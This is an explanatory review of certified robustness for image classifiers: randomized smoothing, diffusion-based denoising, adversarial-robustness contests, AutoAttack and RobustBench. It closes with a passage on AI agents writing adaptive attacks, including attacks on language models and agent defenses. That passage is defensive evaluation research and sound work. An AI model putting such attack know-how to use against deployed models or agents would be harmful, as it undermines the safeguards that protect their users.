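A denoiser can be part of a provably robust system if the defender adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes a majority vote over them. This method, randomized smoothing, guarantees that no change below a certain ℓ2 size can alter the outcome. The best systems with denoisers certify about 70% of ImageNet photographs against changes of ℓ2 size 0.5. Such changes are far smaller than those allowed in the 2017 contest, which had budgets of 4/255 to 16/255 per pixel value. Certifying one photograph can also take minutes.

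### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work uses. The method starts with any classifier f, known as the base classifier, and builds a smoothed classifier g from it:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P[f(x + n) = c]

Here n is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for each pixel value. g returns the class that f most often assigns to noisy copies of x.

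Suppose f chooses the top class with probability at least p, and p is above one-half. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then gives x + δ the same label as x for every δ whose ℓ2 size is below the certified radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28, because 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

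The proof depends on how much two clouds of noisy images overlap. The noisy copies of x form a cloud centered on x, and an attacker who adds δ moves the center to x + δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the two clouds cover mostly the same images, and f gives the same output for each image whichever cloud it came from.

The top class loses the most votes if f's decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to δ, so that the cloud moves straight across it. Even then, the top class keeps a share of

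Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

This share stays above one-half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than the certified radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). In the example, a change of size 0.3 could at worst reduce the top class's share from 90% to 75%, and a change of size 0.64 to 50%. The drop is probably smaller for most classifiers, so g may be robust well beyond R. But we can't prove this from p alone, because for any larger δ there is some classifier with the same p whose vote would change.

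### Why adaptive attacks can't break the certificate

The theorem assumes nothing about f, which can include a denoiser, a rounding step or a long diffusion chain. It holds even if an attacker knows every weight and computes exact gradients. BPDA, EOT and all other attacks search for a harmful δ, and the theorem shows that none exists within the radius. *RRISE* (2026) states that the guarantee holds for any perturbation, "no matter its source".

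HGD had to undo perturbations that an attacker could redesign after seeing the denoiser. In randomized smoothing, the defender chooses the noise, and the attacker can't change its distribution. The defender can therefore measure p by sampling and derive a worst-case guarantee from it. The noise must be unpredictable, because an attacker who knew the exact draws in advance could design an image that fools the classifier on those particular noisy copies.

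Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a radius of at least r. Unlike accuracy under attack, certified accuracy is a lower bound on robustness, apart from a small chance of sampling error. The certificate guarantees only that the label won't change, so a wrong label can also be certified.

### Sampling and abstaining

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it for each image:

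1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Classify another 100,000 copies and count how often that class appears.
3. Calculate a lower limit for p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one-half, report the class and R. Otherwise, abstain.

The number of sampled copies caps the radius R. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit for p is only about 0.99993, so R cannot exceed about 3.8σ. The cap is about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and about 2.5σ with 1,000.

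Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, so certifying all 50,000 in the validation set would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor.

Prediction without a radius is much faster. With 100 copies per photograph and σ = 0.25, it took 0.15 seconds, and the smoothed classifier was 65% accurate. It abstained on 12% of photographs because the vote was too close, compared with 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a change slightly smaller than R, which can't make another class win but can bring the vote so close to a tie that the system usually abstains.

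### A denoiser for known noise

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy copies because even σ = 0.25 is about 64 on the 0–255 scale, far more noise than most training photographs contain. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifier on noisy images.

In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) kept an existing classifier f and put a denoiser D in front of it. For an input x with added Gaussian noise n, the base classifier is f(D(x + n)), and the certificate covers the denoiser and the classifier together. They listed HGD among the image-cleaning defenses that attackers soon broke. Their own denoiser only had to remove the noise that the defense itself added.

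They trained one version to restore the clean pixels and another with what they called the stability loss:

L = cross-entropy between F(D(x + n)) and f(x)

F gives the classifier's probabilities, and f(x) is the label it assigns to the clean image. As with HGD, the fixed classifier guides the denoiser's training. On CIFAR-10, this loss led to higher certified accuracy than pixel restoration, consistent with Liao and colleagues' findings for attacked images.

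On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 4% at radius 0.5 without a denoiser and 33% with one. A denoiser trained on substitute classifiers, without access to the ResNet-50's gradients, reached 31%. A classifier trained on noisy images did much better, at 52%. Salman and colleagues also used denoisers trained on substitute classifiers to protect commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose models they could only query.

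### Diffusion models as denoisers

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, closed that gap with a diffusion model and a classifier that were both already available. The defender only has to find the diffusion model's noise level that matches σ:

σ² = (1 − α) / α

The defense adds the noise and multiplies the result by √α, where α is the diffusion model's measure of how much of the image remains. It then runs the denoiser once and classifies the output. The method resembles DiffPure, but it denoises in a single step and takes a vote over 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet photograph.

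The table shows certified accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in percent. The column for radius 0 gives accuracy on clean images.

| Noise σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The zeros come from the cap on the radius. With σ = 0.25 and 10,000 samples, for example, no photograph can have a radius above 0.8. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy at small radii, so no row is best at every radius.

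The 71.1% at radius 0.5 was 14 percentage points above the previous record. At radius 3, the method did worse than classifiers trained for smoothing, the best of which reached 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a diffusion model given a very noisy image tends to add content that wasn't in the original, sometimes from another class.

For the same reason, one denoising step worked better than the usual long chain. The fresh noise in each step of the chain destroys information about the original, and the model fills in plausible but wrong details. A single step gives a blurrier but more faithful picture. A multi-step method without fresh noise did better still. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per image.

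Training the denoiser on many noise levels also helped. At σ = 0.5, a classifier labeled 72.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after a standard diffusion model cleaned them, compared with 60.1% after cleaning by a denoiser trained only at that noise level.

### Results since 2024

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) adapted the classifier to the denoiser's mistakes in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. When the diffusion model misjudges the noise, the cleaned image equals the original plus σ times the error in the noise estimate. The team searched for noise whose leftover error most confused the classifier, then trained the classifier on the resulting images. The method borrows from adversarial training, but its certificate doesn't depend on finding the worst noise.

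Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) removed the separate denoiser in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*. They trained one network to produce similar representations of the same image at different noise levels, and then to classify noisy images directly.

The next table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent. Each figure is the best over several noise levels, and a dash means the team gave no result.

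| Source | Photographs | Noisy copies of each | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 500 | 100,000 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 10,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Lei and colleagues | 500 | 100,000 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 10,000 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |

The 2025 figures of 74% and 64% have standard errors of more than four points, so the lead at radius 0.5 may be due to chance. The gain at radius 3 is more convincing. Hedayatnia and colleagues also tested a classifier trained on randomly chosen denoiser errors, and it reached only 22% at that radius.

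The choice of classifier also affects certified accuracy. When Lei and colleagues reran the 2022 method with a smaller classifier, its certified accuracy was 61.0% at radius 0.5 and 41.4% at radius 1. Their own network beat both figures but not the 2022 method's original results.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, addressed the trade-off between small and large radii by choosing σ separately for each image. An attacker might try to change that choice, so they used a second smoothed classifier to make it and certified its output too. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. On ImageNet, they report advantages of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The method takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

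In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) certified a whole chain of denoising steps guided by the input image. Guidance had weakened the earlier purifier GDMP, but their proof accounts for it. They treat each guided step as a noisy observation of the input and bound the combined effect of all the steps using differential privacy, a theory of how much one input can influence a random output. They report that one form of guidance improved both certified and clean accuracy on ImageNet.

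A diffusion model can also be the classifier. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, used the model to try to restore an image once for each possible class and chose the class that gave the smallest error. On CIFAR-10, the method certified 70.7% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 65.5% for the best version of the 2022 method. But with 10,000 noisy copies, ten classes and 1,000 noise levels, it runs the network at least 100 million times per image. On ImageNet, with only 1,000 copies and images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, it certified 38.3% at radius 0.5.

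### The cost of a certificate

Lei and colleagues timed several methods on the same type of processor. For one ImageNet photograph and 10,000 noisy copies, the 2022 method took 3 minutes 52 seconds. A method that denoised in several steps and took extra votes took 52 minutes. The smaller version of Lei and colleagues' own network took 6 seconds, and the larger version took 1 minute 41 seconds with 100,000 copies.

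In 2026, researchers were still trying to reduce the computation that certification requires. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with calculations on the classifier's output probabilities and reports a nearly tenfold reduction in computation. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result of the vote, then calibrates its predictions to give radii that hold with high probability. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes substitute certificates that take less computation but have marginal guarantees, which hold on average over many inputs. A defender who needs assurance about one particular image would still want the full procedure.

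Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoided sampling by building networks whose layers cannot increase the distance between two inputs. The gap between the top class's score and its rivals' then gives a certified radius with no chance of sampling error. They scaled the design to between one and two billion parameters and improved on earlier networks of this kind on ImageNet. But the defender has to train a special classifier, whereas denoised smoothing can protect an existing one.

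Even these certificates depend on how the computer does arithmetic. Most robustness proofs assume exact numbers, but deployed networks round at every step. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found inputs for which rounding invalidated the certificates of a formally verified checker. Someone who controlled a network's weights could make the checker issue false certificates for ordinary test images. Murray also built a checker that accounts for rounding.

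### What the radius covers

An ℓ2 radius limits the total change to an image. A radius of 1 covers changing one pixel value by 255 on the 0–255 scale, 100 values by about 25 each, or 1,000 values by about 8 each. This is substantial protection against changes to a small part of the picture.

The guarantee is much weaker against an attacker who can change every value. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each of them by ε gives an ℓ2 size of

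ε · √150,528 ≈ 388ε

The example radius of 0.64 therefore guarantees robustness only within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.64/388, or about 0.4/255. The smallest change that a standard image file can store is 1/255. If the attacker makes that change everywhere, its ℓ2 size is about 1.5, more than twice the certified radius.

Covering the contest's smallest budget, 4/255, would require a radius of 6.1 for an image of this size. With 100,000 samples, σ would have to be at least 1.6, and the classifier would have to give essentially every noisy copy the same label. The largest budget, 16/255, would require a radius of 24 and σ of at least 6.4. At σ = 1.0, the 2022 system already misclassified or abstained on 40% of clean photographs.

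The same ℓ2 radius guarantees a larger ℓ∞ budget on smaller images. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.64 guarantees a budget of almost 3/255. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise, because a viewer or a network can average over neighboring pixels. Defenders can therefore raise σ on larger images, but the budgets guaranteed so far are still much smaller than the contest's.

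By the same arithmetic, this method can't certify DiffPure at the budget its developers used. On CIFAR-10, an attack at 8/255 could move the center of DiffPure's noise cloud by about 10 standard deviations, but a certificate based on 100,000 samples covers at most 3.8. Certifying a move of 10 would require showing that the vote goes wrong less than once in 10²³ draws.

Gaussian noise always gives a guarantee in terms of ℓ2 distance. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work that uses other noise distributions to certify regions of other shapes, along with proofs of the method's limits. An attacker who recolors a photograph or bends it slightly can easily exceed an ℓ2 radius of 1 while leaving the subject recognizable, and the certificate then no longer applies.

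## How have contests and benchmarks for defenses changed since 2017?

Later contests and benchmarks gave attackers much more access to the defenses than the 2017 contest did. RobustBench, the best-known leaderboard, attacks each complete model using that model's own gradients and counts an image as safe only if all four attacks fail. HGD would almost certainly score 0% on it. But RobustBench excludes most purifiers because no standard attack measures them reliably. A fixed set of attacks also can't replace an attack designed for a particular defense.

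### The case for a contest

Kurakin and colleagues organized the 2017 contest because it is hard to judge an attack or a defense on its own. A new attack may beat a defense because the attack is strong or because the researcher implemented the defense badly. A new defense may survive because it is robust or because nobody has tried the right attack. In ordinary machine learning, researchers can test a model on images from the same source as its training images, but an attacker can send inputs of a kind the defender has never seen.

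A proof of robustness would be conclusive, but deep networks are hard to analyze. The organizers saw a contest as a useful step between a proof and a defender's own tests, because independent teams build the attacks and both sides want to win. HGD's history supports the case for independent attackers, since its makers never published an attack on the denoiser and classifier together, and outsiders did so within months.

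A contest also attracts effort that is otherwise hard to get. The 2017 contest drew 156 attacks in three months. The website RobustML, by contrast, collected claims of robustness and relied on volunteers to test them. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues report in *RobustBench* that volunteers did so too rarely for the site to give a full picture of the field.

However, a contest has a deadline, so it captures only the best defenses of its time, as Croce and colleagues point out. Entrants also work toward whatever the rules reward. In 2017, an attacker earned one point per image for fooling HGD, the leading defense, and the same for fooling the weakest, so nobody had a special reason to break HGD.

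### Three choices that limited the 2017 result

Three features of the 2017 design made HGD's victory weak evidence of robustness:

- Attackers could neither see nor query the defenses, so no team could aim an attack at HGD.
- The ranking averaged over all attacks, so many weak attacks outweighed the one that cut HGD's accuracy to 11.8%.
- Attackers and defenders built on the same few public networks. The organizers had chosen ImageNet-style pictures partly so that teams could reuse existing classifiers. That saved the teams work, but it also made many attacks resemble HGD's training data.

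The worst-case score, which the organizers computed afterwards, only partly corrects for the averaging. Suppose one attack fools a defense on half of the images and another attack fools it on the other half. The defense gets 50% on both the average and the worst-case score, yet someone who tries both attacks can fool it on every image. A stricter score takes the worst result for each image separately:

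per-image(d) = (1/N) · Σₖ minₐ [d(a(xₖ)) = yₖ]

An image counts only if the defense labels it correctly under every attack. In the example, this score is 0%.

### 2018: attackers who can query

The next year's contest at NeurIPS changed how much attackers could learn about a defense and how the organizers combined results. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020) explain that resisting attacks made for models in general is much easier than resisting attacks made for one specific model. They therefore let each attack query the defense it faced up to 1,000 times per image. The defense returned only a label, without probabilities or gradients, because a defense can easily mask these and real systems seldom reveal them.

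There was no fixed perturbation budget. Each attack looked for the smallest change that would fool the defense, measured by ℓ2 distance, and the organizers scored a defense d by

score(d) = median over x of [min over a of ‖a(x, d) − x‖₂]

Here a(x, d) is the image that attack a produces from x after querying d, and the minimum runs over the five top-ranked attacks. Only the most successful attack on each image counts, so weak attacks can't raise the score. But the median hides some failures. If a defense is fragile on 40% of the images, making it even more fragile on those images doesn't change its score.

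The defenses had to classify 64-by-64-pixel pictures into 200 classes. They also had to be deterministic, which ruled out the fresh random draws that the second-placed defense and Rafael Moraes's entry had used in 2017. The contest ran from July 18 to November 1, 2018. The defense track had 352 participants, the untargeted attack track 96 and the targeted track 63. Participants made more than 3,000 submissions across the three tracks.

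All three winning defenses used adversarial training. The first-placed team, from the company Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University, used a method called TRADES, which minimizes

ℓ(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of ℓ(f(x), f(x′))

The first term is small when the network labels the clean image x correctly. The second is small when the network's output on every allowed altered version x′ stays close to its output on x. The weight λ sets the balance between the two. Unlike HGD's training, TRADES training searches for a new x′ against the current network at every step. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced TRADES, attackers needed changes 11.41% larger on average to fool the winning entry than to fool the runner-up.

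*Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes the attack that came second in the targeted track, reports that denoisers were "notably absent" from the winning models. Denoisers may have done badly, or few teams may have entered one. The team behind the attack had prepared for denoisers by searching among coarse perturbations first, because it had noticed that the denoisers and random resizing of 2017 both tend to filter out fine detail. This search needed far fewer queries.

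Queries also made shared public models less important. The team that won the untargeted track still began with examples built on its own eleven models. It then queried the defense to find how large each perturbation had to be to change the label, and refined the best one with further queries, whereas attackers in 2017 had to submit their first guess.

After the contest, the organizers ran four gradient-based attacks with full access to the three winning defenses. The winners' advantage over the baseline models carried over to this white-box test only "to a small extent". A high rank in 2018 was therefore better evidence of robustness than one in 2017, but it was still weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who has the weights.

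Testing 100 attacks against 100 defenses, with 200 images and 1,000 queries per image, would require the defenses to classify two billion images, which could take 925 days on one graphics processor. The organizers reduced this to at most 82 days by testing all pairs on ten images, dropping the weaker half of the entries and repeating the process with larger samples. Amazon donated $65,000 worth of computing.

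### A contest that one mistake would decide

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that would have changed all three of the 2017 choices. A defense would label each picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers would have its weights and source code, including the training code. They could submit any picture, with no limit on how far it differed from an existing photograph, as long as every human judge agreed on what it showed. One confident wrong answer would break the defense.

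The planned rules were as follows:

- To qualify, a defense had to label at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures correctly and could abstain on the rest. It also had to withstand every adversarial picture that anyone had already submitted.
- A review board would choose promising defenses and offer a small prize to the first team that broke each one.
- The organizers would publish all the attack pictures at the end of each week, so both sides could learn from them.
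- The first defense to survive 90 days after the board chose it would win half of the total prize money.

A purifier like HGD would have had little chance, since its weights would have been public from the first day and a single misclassified image would have eliminated it.

Such a strict rule gives no credit for partial progress. A defense that fails on one picture in a million is eliminated just like one that fails on all of them, and if every defense is eliminated, the contest doesn't show which was best. Survival shows only that nobody found a mistake in 90 days, which depends on how many people looked and how large the prize was. Brown and colleagues presented the contest as a proposal and asked for comments, so their paper reports no entries or results.

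### 2021: gradients for attacks, but no tailoring

Tsinghua's TSAIL group, which had won in 2017, helped run a contest with the Chinese company Alibaba in 2021. Three of the organizers had been among HGD's six authors. *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and results. It lists image denoising among the many kinds of defense that researchers had proposed, and adds that stronger or adaptive attacks had soon defeated most of them.

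Entrants submitted only attacks. The organizers supplied the defenses, all adversarially trained classifiers from published work. They said they chose these classifiers because they were the best defenses available, their predictions involved no randomness, and their gradients always existed. The contest therefore tested no purifiers. The closest defense was a 152-layer ResNet by Xie and colleagues, probably the one with internal denoising blocks.

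The contest had three stages:

1. Every attack faced 15 known models, 13 trained on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet, with 1,000 images from each dataset.
2. The top 100 teams faced 15 different models, which the organizers kept secret.
3. The top 20 teams faced the same secret models with 10,000 images from each dataset.

The perturbation limits were 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. An attack had to compute fewer than 100 gradients per image on average, and had three hours on one graphics processor to attack all the models. Its score was the average share of images that the models misclassified.

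The attack programs could use each model's gradients, but from the second stage on, the people who wrote them did not know which models the programs would attack. The organizers wanted methods that did not depend on the details of one defense. The attacks were therefore white-box but not adaptive, which is a reasonable test for adversarially trained classifiers but would be a poor one for a defense that masks its gradients.

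More than 1,600 teams took part, and the top six finished within about a fifth of a percentage point of each other, with scores from 50.887 to 51.104. According to the third-placed team, the race was close because about half of the images were easy to attack and about 40% were almost impossible, so the teams were competing over the remaining 10%. The close finish suggests that the teams had found most of the weaknesses within reach, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because several leading teams had improved the same published attack and all of them had the same limit on gradients.

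A sister contest, *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), allowed attackers to make large, visible changes as long as people still recognized the picture.

The table compares the four designs.

| Contest | What attackers could use | How results became a score | Models under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Nothing from the defense | Average over all attacks | Entrants' defenses, many built on public networks |
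| 2018 | Up to 1,000 labels per image | Smallest change by any of five attacks, then the median over images | Entrants' defenses |
| Unrestricted (proposed) | Weights and all code | One confident mistake eliminates a defense | Entrants' defenses, all published |
| 2021 | Outputs and gradients, through an automatic program | Average over models, used to rank attacks | Published, adversarially trained classifiers |

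Tianyu Pang, who worked on HGD and helped organize the 2021 contest, said in a slide presentation that research on defenses had converged on adversarial training. It filled the top places in contests and could withstand adaptive attacks to some extent.

### Guidelines for testing one's own defense

Most defenses never enter a contest, so researchers have also tried to improve the tests that defenders run themselves. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues draw on the lessons of many broken defenses to advise defenders to state a precise threat model, attack the complete defended model with an attack designed for it, and publish the code and weights so that others can attack it too. A defender who runs several attacks should count an image as a success only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them.

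They also recommend tests of the attack itself. Accuracy should fall to 0% if the attacker may change the image without limit, and more steps should not make an attack much stronger once it has converged. A black-box attack that does better than a white-box one is a sign that the white-box attack is broken.

But advice still relies on defenders to think of a good attack and try hard to make it work. The thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 show how often defenders fail to do this, even when they mean to test adaptively.

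### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack takes part of the work out of the defender's hands. It runs four attacks in turn, each on only the images that the earlier ones failed to change:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the classifier's ordinary loss.
2. The same method with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio.
3. FAB, which aims for particular wrong labels and looks for the smallest change that produces them.
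4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

Each attack continues from where the previous one stopped, so the result is automatically a per-image score. The user chooses no settings, so a defender can't weaken the test by choosing poor ones.

The second loss deals with a common accident. A network that multiplies all its logits by 1,000 gives the same labels as before, but its probabilities become so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the ordinary loss to zero. The second-placed team in 2021 blamed this effect for the failure of some attacks. The difference of logits ratio avoids it:

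DLR(x, y) = −(Z_y − max over j ≠ y of Z_j) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

Z_y is the logit of the correct class, and Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the ratio doesn't change.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard with no deadline, built on AutoAttack. Its maintainers rerun the evaluation instead of relying on the defender's figures. For ℓ∞ attacks, it uses budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. When Croce and colleagues described it, it had more than 120 evaluations, and over 80 of the models were available to download.

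They accept only certain kinds of defense. A model must:

- have gradients that are generally not zero;
- give the same output every time for the same input;
- not run an optimization loop, such as a search for a better image, when it classifies.

Croce and colleagues argue that defenses that break these rules and come without a proof often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. Testing such defenses properly takes an attack tailored to each one. Croce and colleagues admit that the rules may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax them if someone finds a reliable standard test.

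RobustBench's rules exclude most of the purifiers that followed HGD. JPEG compression has zero gradients, PixelDefend runs a search, and DiffPure adds random noise, so a purifier's absence from the leaderboard doesn't mean it failed. HGD has none of these features and is eligible. Because RobustBench treats everything from input to logits as one model, AutoAttack would use gradients through the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini did the same when they broke HGD with plain PGD at the leaderboard's ImageNet perturbation budget.

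AutoAttack seems hard to improve on for adversarially trained models. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) presents a faster attack that its developers had entered in the 2021 contest. On five strong CIFAR-10 networks, it lowered accuracy by only 0.06 to 0.10 percentage points more than AutoAttack did.

### Why a fixed set of attacks can mislead again

The four attacks in AutoAttack, like the attacks of 2017, were finished before their designers saw the defenses they would be used on. AutoAttack does have access to the defense's gradients, which the 2017 attackers lacked, and it doesn't average over weak attacks. But if a new defense happens to disrupt all four methods, the package can't devise another attack to get around it.

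Defenders today can also run AutoAttack after every change to a design, whereas the 2017 entrants got only three rounds of feedback. Someone who tries 50 designs and publishes the one with the best score may unintentionally have picked the one that interferes most with AutoAttack rather than the most robust one. Brown and colleagues expected the same problem in the warm-up for their contest, which used three fixed attacks. They predicted that some entrants would tailor defenses to those attacks, that others would overfit to them by accident, and that neither kind of defense would withstand other attacks. This was one reason they wanted live attackers.

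RobustBench has two safeguards. AutoAttack flags its own results when they may be unreliable, and the maintainers invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. If a submitted attack lowers a model's accuracy further, the leaderboard shows the lower figure in a separate column.

Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had brought one model's accuracy more than ten points lower than the gradient attacks had. When they reran it from 30 random starting points instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

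However, the warning sign doesn't always appear. It was absent when the DiffPure paper overestimated the defense's robustness, although the leaderboard would have excluded DiffPure anyway because it is randomized. AutoAttack may also overestimate the robustness of some deterministic defenses with working gradients, but only tailored attacks can show how many.

Some benchmarks also returned to averaging results across attacks. DEEPSEC tested many combinations of attacks and defenses but reported average accuracy over several attacks instead of the worst case. Croce and colleagues list this among several flaws.

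### Can AI agents supply the adaptive attacks?

Tailored attacks take expert time, and experts get little credit for breaking one more defense. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could write these attacks. An agent receives a defense's code, a perturbation budget, 1,000 images and, optionally, the paper about the defense. It has to return altered images within the budget. A computer can score the images by running the defense on them, regardless of how the agent made them.

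To find defenses, the team started with 612,495 research papers and narrowed them down to 211 that proposed clearly different defenses and came with code. They could get only 46 of these to run, mostly because the code relied on outdated software or lacked instructions, which also hinders any later check on old claims. The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations. The team added 24 published defenses that someone had rewritten as clear, short exercises for students.

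The agent worked in four steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most successful model in the first version of the study, and the table shows for how many of the 51 real defenses it completed each step.

| Step | Defenses |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image and get its output | 31 |
| Make the whole calculation differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack (FGSM) | 13 |
| Carry out an iterative attack (PGD) | 11 |

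A defense counted as broken if its accuracy under attack fell below half of its accuracy on clean images. Many attacks failed because of the same gradient problems that had once made purifiers look strong. Agents got stuck on steps with no simple differentiable version, and when a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found the right fix. Old software was also an obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of TensorFlow, a programming library.

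The later conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reports better results. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses, and a group of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the student exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke almost as many exercises as Opus 4 (75% against 79%) but only 13% of the real defenses, so a benchmark made only of exercises would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

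A perfect score may be impossible, because the benchmark includes some adversarially trained models, and a truly robust model can keep more than half of its clean accuracy. The researchers warn that they may have simplified some defenses or chosen poor settings for them, so a successful attack in the benchmark does not prove that the original defense is broken. Attacks on some of the defenses had already been published and may have been in the models' training data, but giving an agent the attack paper hardly improved its results.

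The scores also come from 2025 models, and agents have improved quickly since. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have designed attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 existing methods, and argues that a new defense should at least survive such attacks before anyone believes it is robust.

Contests for language-model defenses have run into the same problems. After people attacked AI agents in one contest, the organizers turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark. The Decoder reports that even the most secure model was vulnerable and that attacks on one model usually worked on others. But the attacks in a fixed benchmark don't adapt to the defense being tested. *AutoDojo* (2026) evaluated ten agent defenses with an attacker that adapts to each one, and found that static benchmarks often make defenses look better than they are.
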